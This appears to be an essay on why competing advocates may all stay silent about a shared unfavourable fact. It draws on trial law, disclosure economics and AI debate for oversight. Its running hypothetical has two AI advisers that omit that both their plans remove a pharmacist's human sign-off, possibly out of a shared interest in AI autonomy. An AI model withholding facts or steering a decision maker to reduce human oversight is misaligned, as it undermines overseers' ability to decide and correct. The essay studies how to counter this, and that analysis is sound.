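# Considerations that no competing advocate has an incentive to raise

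## What competing advocates are expected to reveal, and what they leave out

In an adversarial procedure, rival parties argue their own sides before a decision maker, who then chooses between them. Trials in the United States and England work this way. A contest between two firms for a contract is a looser example, and some proposals for supervising artificial intelligence have two AI systems argue in front of a judge. An advocate is a person, firm or system that supplies arguments or evidence and gains if the decision goes its way. The decision maker may be a judge, an official, a customer or someone using an AI product.

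Rival advocates bring out what helps at least one of them. If a fact or an option would hurt them all, none of them has a reason to mention it, and the decision maker may never learn that it exists, even if no advocate lies.

### The case for rivalry

The usual defence of adversarial procedure starts from the decision maker's ignorance. A judge new to a dispute does not know which witness holds a grudge or which invoice is missing, but the opposing lawyer knows or has every reason to find out. Each side looks for the weak points in the other's case, so the judge only has to weigh what the two sides present. In 1970 the legal scholar Monroe Freedman made a strong version of this claim, arguing that partisan investigation on each side makes it as likely as possible that "all relevant facts will be ferreted out".

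Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested that claim in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*. They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in an invented stabbing case where the issue was self-defence. They told half of the students to serve a client, with pay that depended partly on the verdict, and told the rest to help the judge decide fairly. Each student bought facts from the experimenters, at a price that rose with every purchase, and then chose which ones to pass on. The partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their own client. Yet when the evidence was evenly balanced, the combined facts from two opposed partisans were balanced too, because each supplied what the other held back. When the evidence ran three to one against a party, the facts that the opposed pair passed on ran only about 64 to 36 against that party.

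An employer often cannot see how hard an investigator is working. In *Advocates*, the economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) model an employer who has this problem and can tie pay only to the final decision. In their model, two advocates with opposed interests serve the employer better than one unbiased investigator, because they either turn up more information or cost less.

The same reasoning lies behind AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge rewards the more convincing one. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model, though *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a reason to prefer a person. As *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it, each debater is meant to identify a flaw in one part of the opponent's argument, then a flaw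 within that part, until the disagreement is small enough for a person to judge directly. The judge rewards persuasiveness, which may differ from honesty, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). The method therefore assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story, and one defended the right answer to a hard question about it while the other defended a wrong one. The judge could not read the story and saw only the short excerpts that the debaters chose to reveal. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates, compared with 74 percent when they heard a single adviser who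 had a 50 percent chance of arguing for the wrong answer. About half of the judges' errors with a single adviser came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence, which is harder to do against an opponent who has read the same story.

### A point needs someone who gains by making it

In both experiments, somebody always stood to gain from the truth, which is not guaranteed outside the laboratory. In the stabbing case, Lind and colleagues had eight law students rate every fact beforehand by how far it favoured one fighter or the other, so any fact that hurt one side's case helped the other's. In the New York debates, each question came with four possible answers. The experimenters kept two, one of which was always correct, and one debater's score always rose with the judge's confidence in the correct answer.

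Advocates raise a point when they expect to gain from it. If none of them expects to gain, the person deciding won't hear the point, however much it matters to the decision.

Marvin Frankel argued cases before he became a federal trial judge in New York, and after nine years in that job he thought the legal profession was fooling itself about how much truth its contests produced. In *The Search for Truth* (1975), he wrote that courts "wait passively for what the parties will present" and often do not even suspect what the parties have left out. He thought it rare in civil cases for either side to want the whole truth from the witnesses. He also had little faith in judges who interrupt with their own questions, because such a judge may expose one side's secret and never learn of the other's. Frankel admitted that he was generalising from experience and from talk with colleagues, without figures.

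American courts have made judges' passivity a rule. Under the principle of party presentation, the parties frame the issues and the court rules on those. The US Supreme Court's *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025) concerned a Maryland murder trial in which a juror visited the crime scene on his own. The convicted man, Jeremiah Sweeney, later argued that his lawyer should have had the other jurors questioned about it. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the broader ground that the juror, judge and lawyer had all failed. The Supreme Court reversed because Sweeney had never made that claim and the state had never had a chance to answer it. There is a real fairness argument for the rule, but it means that a judge who notices an unraised point may have to leave it alone. Courts don't always follow the rule, and JD Supra's *Party Presentation At The Supreme Court* observes that for nearly every issue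 lost because the parties failed to present it, there is another that a court chose to reach anyway.

Competition sometimes leads advocates to withhold information. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two drug makers, each deciding whether to let customers find out if its drug will work for them. Each drug works for one customer in five. Half of the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if they think it is more likely than not to work. If both firms stay silent, each sells to 25 percent of customers. If both disclose, each sells to 34 percent. But if only one discloses, it sells to 20 percent and its rival to 40, because most of the customers who always buy learn that the first drug won't work for them and buy the other. Each firm therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so both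 stay silent, and both firms and customers are worse off than if both had disclosed.

Gentzkow and Kamenica note that the problem disappears if each firm can also publish the facts about its rival's drug, since each would gladly do so. This solution works only if the unfavorable fact is about just one firm's drug.

### Two plans for a pharmacy

In this invented example, the same awkward fact applies to both advocates' proposals. A hospital wants to reorganise its pharmacy, where a pharmacist now checks and signs off every prescription before the drug goes to the ward. The director asks two AI advisers for plans. The first proposes a central robot that fills all orders, with software that compares each prescription with the patient's record. The second proposes locked cabinets on the wards, which release a drug as soon as the software approves it. The director then has the advisers debate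 the two plans.

Both advocates argue well. The first points out that ward cabinets run short of unusual drugs at night. The second replies that when a central robot breaks down, the whole hospital waits for its drugs. Each finds a mistake in the other's costings. Everything they say is true, and by the end the director knows far more about robots and cabinets than she could have found out alone.

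Both plans also end the pharmacist's sign-off. Neither adviser mentions that the hospital could keep it with the robot, the cabinets or its current shelves. The first adviser cannot gain an advantage by objecting that the cabinets end the sign-off, because its own robot does the same. Raising the issue might also lead the director to turn down both plans. She chooses the cabinets, believing that two determined opponents have left nothing out.

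A shared omission is a relevant point that every advocate present knows and prefers to leave out. A point is relevant if the decision maker might choose differently after hearing it. Each advocate has its own sufficient reason to keep quiet, so they need not have agreed on anything or even communicated. An AI system can "prefer" an omission in this sense if its training has left it inclined to favour one outcome over another, and the word implies nothing about its inner life.

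The two advisers may well be honest. An honest AI, as meant here, never states what it believes to be false or sets out to mislead, but it may choose which truths to volunteer. If the director had asked whether the sign-off could stay, an honest adviser would have told her that it could, but she did not ask. It is sometimes hard to distinguish leaving something out from setting out to mislead. An adviser that simply argued for the plan it had come to defend would not have set out to mislead her, but one that kept steering the conversation back to robots and cabinets so that she would think nothing else was possible would have, even if everything it said was true.

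Honesty is therefore a weaker protection than it sounds. Much of the theory of AI debate deals with a different danger, dishonest arguments, which are absent from the hospital case. The major obstacle that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes is the obfuscated argument, a dishonest argument that a debater can produce with little effort but the opponent cannot refute efficiently.

Two rival systems might both want the pharmacist gone because they share an interest in greater AI autonomy, meaning the range of decisions an AI system may take without human approval. Whether real systems share that interest is an empirical question. The structure of the case does not depend on the answer, since two human consultants who both sell automation would also have a reason to keep quiet.

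### Other reasons why nobody speaks

When no advocate mentions a point, the director cannot tell why. Some possible causes have nothing to do with a shared preference.

Suppose a hospice across the road borrows drugs from the hospital pharmacy at weekends, and both plans would end this. Neither adviser mentions it, because neither stands to gain or lose by it. The hospice is an absent party, someone the decision affects who has no advocate in the proceeding. The advisers merely lack a reason to mention the hospice, whereas they have a reason to keep quiet about the sign-off. The two situations often occur together. The hospital's pharmacists, for example, are also an absent party, and their advocate would bring up the sign-off immediately.

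Or suppose that the floor of the pharmacy cannot bear the robot's weight. The second adviser would gain by raising this, but neither adviser knows it. In cases of shared ignorance like this one, a relevant point goes unmentioned because no advocate knows it, whatever their incentives. Rivalry could help by making people search harder, but in the law students' experiment it did so only for partisans who were losing. When three quarters of the facts ran against them, they bought about 26 facts each, compared with about 20 for neutral students. With balanced or favourable evidence there was no reliable difference. Opposed pairs passed on between 18 and 19 distinct facts and neutral pairs just under 20, a gap that could easily be chance. Students buying facts from an experimenter are weak evidence about litigators, who have months to search and a client to pay for it. Still, the result doesn't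 support the idea that rivals generally search harder.

Advocates also overlook material that is available to them. In 46 percent of the mistaken verdicts in the New York debates, the debater on the correct side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in a story both sides could read. Michael and colleagues expect such oversights to become rarer as debaters improve. There is no reason to expect the same of omissions both sides share, since a more skilful advocate is also better at seeing which subjects to avoid.

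Some points deserve to go unmentioned. Both advisers know that either plan would mean a new brand of label paper, and both leave it out because it is trivial. An outsider cannot always tell that a point was left out for good reason. Frankel also worried that judges who ask their own questions would chase ideas that better-informed lawyers had already looked into and dropped.

It can be hard to tell why neither side in a real case raised a point. In *Margolin v. NAIJ* (2026), an association of immigration judges had challenged a rule requiring the judges to get approval before giving public speeches about their official duties. Both sides accepted that a federal statute sends certain workplace complaints to a special board and keeps them out of the ordinary courts. They disputed only whether this complaint was one of them. The appeals court asked whether the board, which had lost members and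 no longer had a quorum, still worked as Congress had intended. The Supreme Court reversed because neither side had raised that question. The association would have gained by winning on it, but had conceded the point, in line with the Supreme Court's earlier decisions. The likelier explanations for its silence are therefore that its lawyers thought the argument hopeless or never thought of it.

Whether more competition helps depends on why a consideration was left out. Suppose the director invites a third adviser with another scheme for automation. The newcomer will criticize both the robot and the cabinets, but if the new scheme also removes the pharmacist, the newcomer won't mention the sign-off either. Ten more such advisers wouldn't change that, but one advocate for the pharmacists would. More advisers may help expose the weak floor, since every rival of the robot has a reason to check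 it. The hospice will come up only if a newcomer happens to profit from the weekend loans. On the label paper, more advocates would only waste the director's time.

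## When rivalry between advocates brings out every relevant fact

Economists have studied when a decision maker can rely on interested parties to tell her everything. Much of their work assumes verifiable disclosure, meaning that advocates may withhold facts but cannot make false claims undetected. An honest AI adviser is roughly in this position, as is a company that must publish its real test results or none. In this setting, a decision maker can sometimes learn the whole truth from a single advocate.

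### How silence unravels

Suppose a supplier of pharmacy robots knows how good its machine is and can prove it by showing its test records. A hospital knows only that machines come in four equally common grades, worth to the hospital $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000 a year. It will pay whatever it expects the machine to be worth.

If suppliers of every grade kept their records closed, the hospital would pay the average, $25,000. The supplier of a $40,000 machine would do better by opening its records. The hospital would then know that a silent supplier has one of the three lower grades, and would pay it only $20,000. The supplier of a $30,000 machine would then have a reason to open its records too. That would lower the price a silent supplier gets to $15,000, so the supplier of a $20,000 machine would also open its records. The hospital would then know that a silent supplier has the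 worst machine, and would pay it $10,000. Economists call this unravelling. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces the argument to a 1980 paper by Grossman and Hart and to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981.

By the end, the hospital treats an advocate's silence on a known question as a sign that the answer is unfavourable. This sceptical inference also works against vagueness. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a seller who can prove that quality lies within some range without saying where. The buyer assumes the lowest quality in whatever range the seller proves, so the seller always proves that quality is at least its true level. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2011) restate this result in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games*.

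Interpreting a seller's silence can take a lot of reasoning. In Heifetz and colleagues' proof, the buyer and seller take turns working out what the other would do, starting from the best grade. With four grades, the buyer reads complete silence as the lowest grade only at the seventh step. Few hospital directors reason like that, but they could reach the same conclusion with the simple rule of assuming the worst about anything the supplier will not prove.

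Silence is less informative if disclosure is expensive. If opening the records cost $8,000, the suppliers of the two best machines would still do it. The supplier of a $20,000 machine would not, because it would keep $12,000 after the cost but could get $15,000 by staying silent. The hospital would then be unable to tell the two lowest grades apart. *Covert learning and disclosure* also mentions another difficulty, which is that the audience may not know what an advocate is able to disclose. If some suppliers have never tested their machines, a supplier with bad results can stay silent and pass for one of them.

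What the hospital can do with the information also matters. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) considers decision makers who choose from a short list of options, as a hospital director usually does. Suppose the robot has a fixed price of $24,000 a year and the hospital can only buy it or decline. If no supplier opens its records, the average machine is worth $25,000, so the hospital buys. The supplier of the best machine already has its sale and gains nothing by proving the machine's quality. Half the time, the hospital pays $24,000 for a machine worth $20,000 or less. A hospital that assumed the worst would avoid this, because it would turn silent suppliers away and suppliers of the two better grades would then open their records. But the suppliers' incentives don't force the hospital to assume the worst.

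The supplier in these examples always wants the hospital to think more highly of its machine. The director must know this to draw a sceptical inference from the supplier's silence, since a director who does not know which answer an advocate wants cannot tell what it is withholding. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines a broader class of cases, including some in which advocates may prefer not to be distinguished from others, and finds that outcomes can range from full disclosure to none.

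### Silence on a question nobody has thought of

A decision maker can draw a sceptical inference from silence only if she knows that the question exists. The hospital director knows that robots differ in reliability, so she notices if a supplier says nothing about it. But she may never have wondered whether the pharmacist's sign-off could stay, in which case she does not notice that the advisers never mention it.

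Heifetz and colleagues add unawareness to the seller's problem. Their product varies in two respects, and the buyer has thought of only one. He unknowingly assumes a default value for the other. The seller can prove facts about either feature, but proving anything about the neglected one makes the buyer aware of it. A seller with good news about it therefore brings it up, and a seller with bad news doesn't. Unravelling still reveals the feature the buyer knows about, so he may feel well informed even though he has overpaid because of the other. If he had known about both features, he would have learned everything.

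Li and Schipper tested this in an experiment in *Disclosure under Unawareness*. One group of buyers knew that two features of a product varied, while another knew of only one. As predicted, information unraveled in the informed group and not in the other. Closer analysis showed, however, that the difference came from some sellers who naively mentioned the unknown feature and confused their buyers. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that sellers strategically keep quiet, but it does suggest that buyers who first hear of a feature during a negotiation may not know how to interpret what they are told about it.

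Relevant facts can also go unmentioned in contracting. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) models a buyer who designs a contract without realising how low a contractor's costs could be. No contractor, whatever its own costs, gains by telling her, so she never finds out.

### When a rival can replace scepticism

Milgrom and Roberts tested the conventional view that competition between advocates brings out all the relevant information. They found that a strategically sophisticated decision maker who knows which questions matter and what the advocates want may not need competition. Competition might help a decision maker who is unsophisticated or too poorly informed to be sceptical, but it is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information.

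Suppose a director believes whatever her advisers prove to her and draws no conclusion from what they leave out. Suppose also that whenever she is about to choose wrongly, at least one adviser would be better off with the choice she would make if she knew everything. That adviser knows the truth and can prove it, so it speaks, and she changes her mind. She therefore avoids every mistake, even if she had never thought of the question before. The argument requires that there be such an adviser for every mistake she could make, in every possible state of the world.

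Milgrom and Roberts identify two situations in which competition between advocates can bring out every relevant fact. In the first, the advocates' interests are strongly opposed, so a mistake that helps one of them usually hurts another. In the second, the decision maker aims to advance the advocates' own welfare. For example, a mediator might divide an estate to make two sisters as well off as possible in total. If a missing fact leads to a worse division, the total falls, so at least one sister is worse off than under the right division and has a reason to supply the fact.

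The hospital case fits neither exception, because the director decides for patients and staff, and both of her advisers lose if she turns down automation. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that good decisions in such cases require both competition and sophisticated scepticism. Someone who has never wondered about a hidden charge will not be suspicious when no seller mentions it, and hidden fees persist in some competitive markets.

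### What silence is worth to the hospital's advisers

In the hospital case, suppose each adviser gets 1 if the director chooses their plan and 0 otherwise. The director would reject both plans if she knew that she could keep the sign-off. Without that information, she finds the plans equally good and picks one at random, so each adviser expects 0.5. If either adviser tells her, both get 0. Speaking therefore lowers each adviser's expected payoff by 0.5, and a reward for speaking would have to exceed that amount to reverse the incentive.

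The advisers' payoffs add up to 1 if the decision maker picks a plan and 0 if she picks neither, so their contest is not a constant-sum game, in which the total would be the same whatever she did. She could make it one by promising each adviser 0.5 if she rejects both plans. Each adviser would then expect 0.5 whether the sign-off was hidden or revealed, and so would have no motive to hide it or to reveal it.

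Suppose instead that after a rejection she still pays a total of 1, with 0.7 going to the adviser who told her about the sign-off and 0.3 to the other, or 0.5 to each if both told her.

| Payment if the director rejects both plans | Both advisers stay silent | One adviser speaks | Both speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| 0.5 to each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
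| 0.7 to the adviser who speaks, 0.3 to the other | 0.5 each | 0.7 for the speaker, 0.3 for the other | 0.5 each |

Under the unequal payment, an adviser does better by speaking, whether or not its rival does. Speaking raises the adviser's payoff from 0.5 to 0.7 if the rival is silent, and from 0.3 to 0.5 if the rival speaks.

Now suppose the debate has gone badly for the robot, and both advisers think the director is 90 percent likely to choose the cabinets. With no payment for rejection, the cabinet adviser would give up 0.9 by mentioning the sign-off, while the robot adviser would give up only 0.1. An adviser certain to lose would give up nothing. The equal payment of 0.5 had no effect when the chances were even, but now it gives the robot adviser a reason to mention the sign-off, because getting both plans rejected would raise its expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.5. A director who has promised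 this payment might therefore learn more if she told both advisers which way she was leaning and let them speak again.

An adviser generally speaks if the payment for speaking is larger than its chance of winning. Two advisers cannot both have a better than even chance, so any payment above 0.5 should be enough for at least one of them to speak. But both may believe their chances are better than even. If each is 80 percent sure of winning, a payment of 0.7 is too small and both stay silent.

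The bonus can also reward false alarms. Suppose that both plans would in fact keep the sign-off. An adviser with an even chance of winning could still tell the director that they would end it. If she believed this and rejected both, the adviser would collect 0.7 instead of an expected 0.5. She therefore has to check such claims before paying. Suppose she gives nothing to an adviser she catches in a false alarm and chooses its rival's plan. She will then deter an adviser with an even chance of winning if she catches more than 29 percent of false alarms. An adviser with a 10 percent chance has less to lose by reporting a problem, whether real or invented, so she would have to catch more than 86 percent to deter it.

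An honest adviser would not invent a problem, but the director may not know whether her advisers are honest. She can easily check the sign-off by reading the two plans. It would be much harder to check a claim that the software in both plans will start to miss drug interactions after two years.

### Gentzkow and Kamenica's test

The hospital example has two advisers and one hidden fact. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) gives a test that works for any number of advocates, called senders, and any finite set of possible facts. The senders begin with no private information. Each chooses what to investigate, at no cost, and can prove what it finds. The decision maker sees which investigations the senders have chosen, updates her beliefs correctly and acts. A sender can add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it.

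An equilibrium is a situation in which no sender can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, a sender can only add information. So with two or more senders, an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when no sender would gain by revealing more at any belief the decision maker might end up with.

The test has a geometric form. Suppose there is one yes-or-no question, and let μ be the probability that the decision maker gives to "yes". For each sender i, draw a graph of its expected payoff, v̂ᵢ(μ), against μ. Then imagine a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. The string is a second curve, Vᵢ(μ), the lowest one that never dips below the graph and never bends upward. Revealing more splits a belief into several possible beliefs that average out to the original. A decision maker at 40 percent might end up at 0 or at 80, with equal chances. The sender's expected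 payoff from that split lies on the straight line between the two end points on its graph. If the line passes above the graph at 40 percent, the sender gains by revealing more. Where the graph touches the string, no such line passes above it. The beliefs that can occur in equilibrium are therefore those at which every sender's graph touches its own string:

v̂ᵢ(μ) = Vᵢ(μ) for every sender i.

In the hospital, let μ be the director's probability that both plans end a sign-off she could keep. Suppose she rejects both plans if μ is above 50 percent. With no payment for rejection, each adviser's graph is level at 0.5 up to that point and then drops to 0. The string runs level to 50 percent and then slopes down to 0 at 100 percent. The two touch from 0 to 50 percent and again at 100. If the director starts at 20 percent, she may stay there, because neither adviser gains by telling her more. If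 she starts at 60 percent, the advisers get nothing if they stay silent, so each has a reason to reveal something that might clear the plans, and she learns at least a little. But Gentzkow and Kamenica's decision maker assigns a probability to every possibility, which a director who has never thought of the sign-off cannot do.

### Why disclosure and silence can both be stable

With two or more senders, full disclosure is always an equilibrium in this model, even if every sender would rather the decision maker knew nothing. If the robot adviser is going to tell the director everything, the cabinet adviser cannot prevent that and loses nothing by telling everything too. The same holds with the roles reversed, so both may disclose everything only because each expects the other to.

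Both advisers may also stay silent. If the cabinet adviser is quiet and the director is not suspicious, the robot adviser would lose 0.5 by speaking, so it stays quiet too. The mathematics does not determine which of the two outcomes will occur.

There are good reasons to expect both advisers to stay silent. With no payment for rejection, each gets 0.5 if both stay silent and 0 otherwise. Silence is therefore never worse than speaking, and it is the better choice if there is even a small chance that the rival will also stay silent. Gentzkow and Kamenica call full disclosure by senders who all prefer silence "a seemingly unappealing prediction". They point out that when one equilibrium reveals more than another, every sender likes the less revealing one at least as well, and they find it reasonable to expect the least informative equilibrium.

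### More senders, and more opposed ones

Adding a sender to a group of two or more can remove equilibria but never create them, because an equilibrium now also requires that the new sender can't gain by revealing more. Full disclosure always remains an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica conclude that more senders tend to reveal more information.

Adding another automation adviser would not help the hospital director, but adding an advocate for the pharmacists would. With three automation advisers, each one's graph would be level at a third up to 50 percent and then drop to 0, so it would touch its string at the same beliefs as before. An advocate for the pharmacists gets 0 if the director chooses a plan and 1 if she rejects both, so this advocate's graph touches its string only at 0 percent and above 50 percent. The only beliefs at which all the advocates' graphs touch their strings are now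 0 and 100 percent, so full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

Greater opposition between two senders also removes equilibria. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if some group of senders has payoffs that always add up to zero and at least one sender in the group has a graph that is not a straight line between any two certainties. Adding a fixed amount to everyone's payoff changes no incentives, so the same holds for any constant-sum game. The hospital fails the second condition if each adviser is paid 0.5 on rejection. The game is then constant-sum, but each adviser's graph is completely flat, so silence, full disclosure and everything in between are equilibria. The unequal payment works by rewarding the adviser who speaks, whereas payoffs in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model depend only on the facts and on what the decision maker does.

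In one example, the judge in a criminal trial initially thinks the defendant is 30 percent likely to be guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor working alone would choose an investigation that leaves the judge either certain of innocence or convinced that guilt and innocence are equally likely, and would win convictions in 60 percent of cases. A defence lawyer working alone would investigate nothing, and the judge would acquit everyone. When both take part, the judge always learns whether the defendant is guilty.

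In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2022) reach nearly the same conclusion for advocates who commission separate studies and cannot coordinate the results. Either advocate could reveal everything on its own, and one's gain is the other's loss, so neither can end up better or worse off than under full disclosure. If a remaining doubt favours one of them, the other would rather clear it up. Payoffs that are close to zero-sum still produce almost full disclosure. But if the advocates have only a very limited choice of studies, the result can fail, and competition can even reduce what the decision maker learns.

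Ravindran and Cui also point out that when a decision maker has only two options and the advocates care only about which one she takes, any two advocates who want different options are in effect playing a zero-sum game. A choice between conviction and acquittal is an example. The guarantee does not apply to the hospital director because she has a third option, which both advisers like least, although she seems to have only two when she hears the case for the robot against the case for the cabinets.

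### What happens when opponents share an interest

Gentzkow and Kamenica also show how a shared interest can undo the benefit of opposition. They alter the trial so that the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the only question is whether the CIA obtained the confession lawfully or by torture. The lawyers still want opposite verdicts, but any evidence about the CIA's methods will help terrorist groups train their members, which neither lawyer wants. The parameter c measures how heavily both lawyers weigh this harm.

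If c is below 4, the lawyers' opposition leads the judge to learn the truth. If c is above 25, neither lawyer wants to reveal anything. Between those values, the judge's final probability must be at least 1/√c above or below one half. If c = 16 and the judge starts out 30 percent sure that the confession was lawful, she may finish anywhere from 0 to 25 percent sure or from 75 to 100. In the least informative of these equilibria, she becomes 75 percent sure in one case out of ten and convicts, and in the other nine she drops to 25 percent and acquits. She therefore reaches the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, even though the two lawyers want opposite verdicts.

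Their advertising example is even closer to the hospital case. Two firms sell rival products, and there are three possibilities: both products are bad, both are good, or only the second firm's is good. Each firm can publish evidence about either product. Customers always find out whether the second firm's product is the only good one, because the second firm wants them to believe it is and the first doesn't. If it isn't, they may never find out whether both products are good or both are bad, since both firms want them to believe both are good. Likewise, the director can learn exactly how the cabinets compare with the robot without learning whether she should want either.

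These conclusions depend on counting everything the advocates care about. If two AI debaters care about anything besides their debate reward, fixing the total of their rewards does not make the contest constant-sum.

Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that even when competition increases disclosure, it can leave the decision maker worse off by revealing the wrong things. In one example, she faces an important question and a minor one. Two senders with identical interests would like to answer the important question and leave the minor one open. But if each reveals the answer to the minor question, they have already lost the outcome they wanted, and neither gains by adding the important answer. A single sender would have answered the important question. The model also assumes that the decision maker can absorb everything without effort, so no sender can hide a fact among useless ones. That assumption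 is doubtful in lawsuits, where one side may send the other ten boxes of documents.

### When the experts can lie

All of these results assume that advocates can prove the facts they present. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) drops that assumption. Its experts know the truth but cannot prove it, and they may lie. Each wants a decision somewhat different from the one that is best for the decision maker.

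A decision maker who hears two experts speak once each, in turn, never learns the whole truth. If one expert would push her choice up and the other would push it down, consulting both still helps, and an extended debate with rebuttals can bring out everything. If both would push her in the same direction, hearing both is never better than hearing one, and extending the debate does not bring out everything either.

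The hospital's advisers are honest, so the director can believe what they tell her. When facts are verifiable, two like-minded advisers might also both disclose everything because each expects the other to. If the director could not rely on their word, and their only bias was towards automation, a second adviser would not help her, however many rounds she let them argue.

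## Why rivals stay silent about the same thing

The hospital's two advisers keep quiet about the sign-off because it counts against both their plans. Rivals can also keep quiet about something that one of them would seem to gain by raising. For example, a firm that discovers a competitor is overcharging customers without their noticing may not tell them.

### Informed customers who stay where they are

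*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) uses an invented hotel example to explain why a firm might stay silent. Hilton spends $100 to provide a room. Its guests choose a hotel by room price alone, then spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which cost Hilton nothing. Competition drives prices down until they just cover costs, so Hilton advertises the room at $80 and makes up the other $20 on the extras.

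A rival chain called Transparent considers exposing this. It would charge $100 for a room, give the extras away and warn everyone about Hilton. Suppose the warning is free and every guest believes it. A guest who now knows about the extras can also avoid most of them by bringing a mobile phone or taking a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. She would pay $10 to avoid that inconvenience.

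| The informed guest's choice | Room | Extras, or the trouble of avoiding them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton, buying the extras | $80 | $20 | $100 |
| Hilton, avoiding the extras | $80 | $10 | $90 |
| Transparent | $100 | $0 | $100 |

A guest who learns about Hilton's hidden costs from its rival Transparent still stays at Hilton. Transparent's campaign costs Hilton $20 for every guest who listens, but brings Transparent no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing": a customer who learns about a hidden cost becomes less profitable to serve, so neither her supplier nor its rival gains by teaching her. They see the same problem in investment funds. A fund company could explain that picking stocks doesn't work and that investors should look at fees, but its customers would then buy index funds, on which it earns little.

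The informed guest's bargain depends on other guests staying uninformed. If half of Hilton's guests already avoided the extras, Hilton would earn an average of only $10 per guest from extras and would have to charge $90 for the room. Avoiding the extras would then bring an informed guest's total to $100, the same as at Transparent. With these numbers, more than half of the guests must be unaware of the extras for the curse to hold. If all guests thought about the extras, they would assume that a hotel that hid its prices for them charged a lot, and hotels would start disclosing those prices.

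Many customers seem to be unaware of these costs. Gabaix and Laibson cite a British survey in which about half of the respondents had no idea what their own bank charged for common services. They also cite a finding that only 3 percent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although the ink costs ten times as much as the printer over its life. These figures show that firms have something to hide, but they don't explain why rivals don't reveal it.

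Information can even do harm if it reaches too few people. *Add-on Pricing, Naive Consumers, and the Hidden Welfare Costs of Education* (2011) concludes that educating customers may lower welfare if firms don't change their prices and disclosures in response. In the hotel example, each newly informed guest saves $10 but Hilton loses $20, a combined loss of $10. That loss comes from the trouble the guest takes to avoid services that cost nothing to provide.

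Gabaix and Laibson's result holds for any number of competing hotels, but it depends on how warnings spread. Wenzel's *Consumer myopia, competition and the incentives to unshroud add-on information* changes the model so that a warning has more effect when more firms give it. Hiding add-on information then becomes less common as the number of firms grows. If warnings also cost money, adding firms can increase or decrease disclosure.

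Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) measured how much a seller loses by being open about its own fees. In a field experiment with several million users of StubHub, a ticket resale site, they varied whether mandatory fees appeared at the start or only late in the purchase. Users who did not see the fees at the start spent about 21 percent more and were 14 percent more likely to complete a purchase. Those who saw the fees early bought fewer tickets and also chose cheaper seats, which explains part of the difference in spending. StubHub therefore had a strong reason not to show its fees early before its rivals did. The experiment did not test whether a rival could have won those buyers by warning them about the fees, which is the harder part of Gabaix and Laibson's argument.

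### When the truth would empty the market

The hotels don't profit from their silence in the end, because competition makes them return the $20 to guests through cheaper rooms. *The Market for Deceptive Products* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2012) studies markets in which firms keep some of the money, such as banking. A bank can't lower the advertised price of an account much below zero, because people would open accounts just to collect the payment. If the hidden fees are large enough, every bank makes money on every customer and would like more customers.

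Suppose an account is worth $100 a year to a customer and costs $60 to run. It is free to open, but customers end up paying $150 in unforeseen fees, so a bank earns $90 on each of them. A bank could instead expose the whole industry's fees and offer an account for $100 in total. It would win every customer but earn only $40 on each, since nobody who knows the full price will pay more than the account is worth. If there are two equal banks and both stay silent, each earns $90 on half of the customers. That averages $45 for every customer in the market, more than the $40 it would earn by exposing the fees. With three equal banks, the average from staying silent falls to $30, so at least one will expose the fees.

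In general, let s be a bank's share of the market, f the advertised price, a the hidden fee, c the cost and v what the account is worth to a customer. If f + a is more than v, the bank stays silent as long as

s(f + a − c) ≥ v − c.

Now suppose the account costs $110 to run, more than it is worth to anyone. A silent bank still earns $40 on each customer. A bank that exposed the fees could charge at most $100 and would lose $10 on each. So no bank will expose the fees, however many banks there are. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that if hidden fees survive in an industry where many firms compete fiercely, customers would probably be better off without the product. A better product can also keep firms silent. Once investors can buy a cheap index fund, a company selling an expensive fund can't win informed investors by exposing its rivals' fees, because those investors will buy the index fund.

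Firms can also strengthen each other's reasons for silence without discussing it. Suppose one of the three banks with $60 costs finds a way to raise the hidden fee from $150 to $190, and lets the others copy it. Each bank now earns about $43 for every customer in the market by staying silent, which is more than the $40 from speaking, so the bank that would have exposed the fees no longer wants to. A bank may therefore benefit when its rivals copy a new hidden charge.

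Openness is always an equilibrium in this model, as it is in Gentzkow and Kamenica's. But Heidhues and colleagues think silence is more plausible wherever it is also an equilibrium, because all the banks prefer it and because it becomes the only equilibrium if exposing the fees costs anything.

The hospital's advisers are in the position of the banks with $110 costs, since a fully informed director would want neither of their plans.

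### When speaking is expensive

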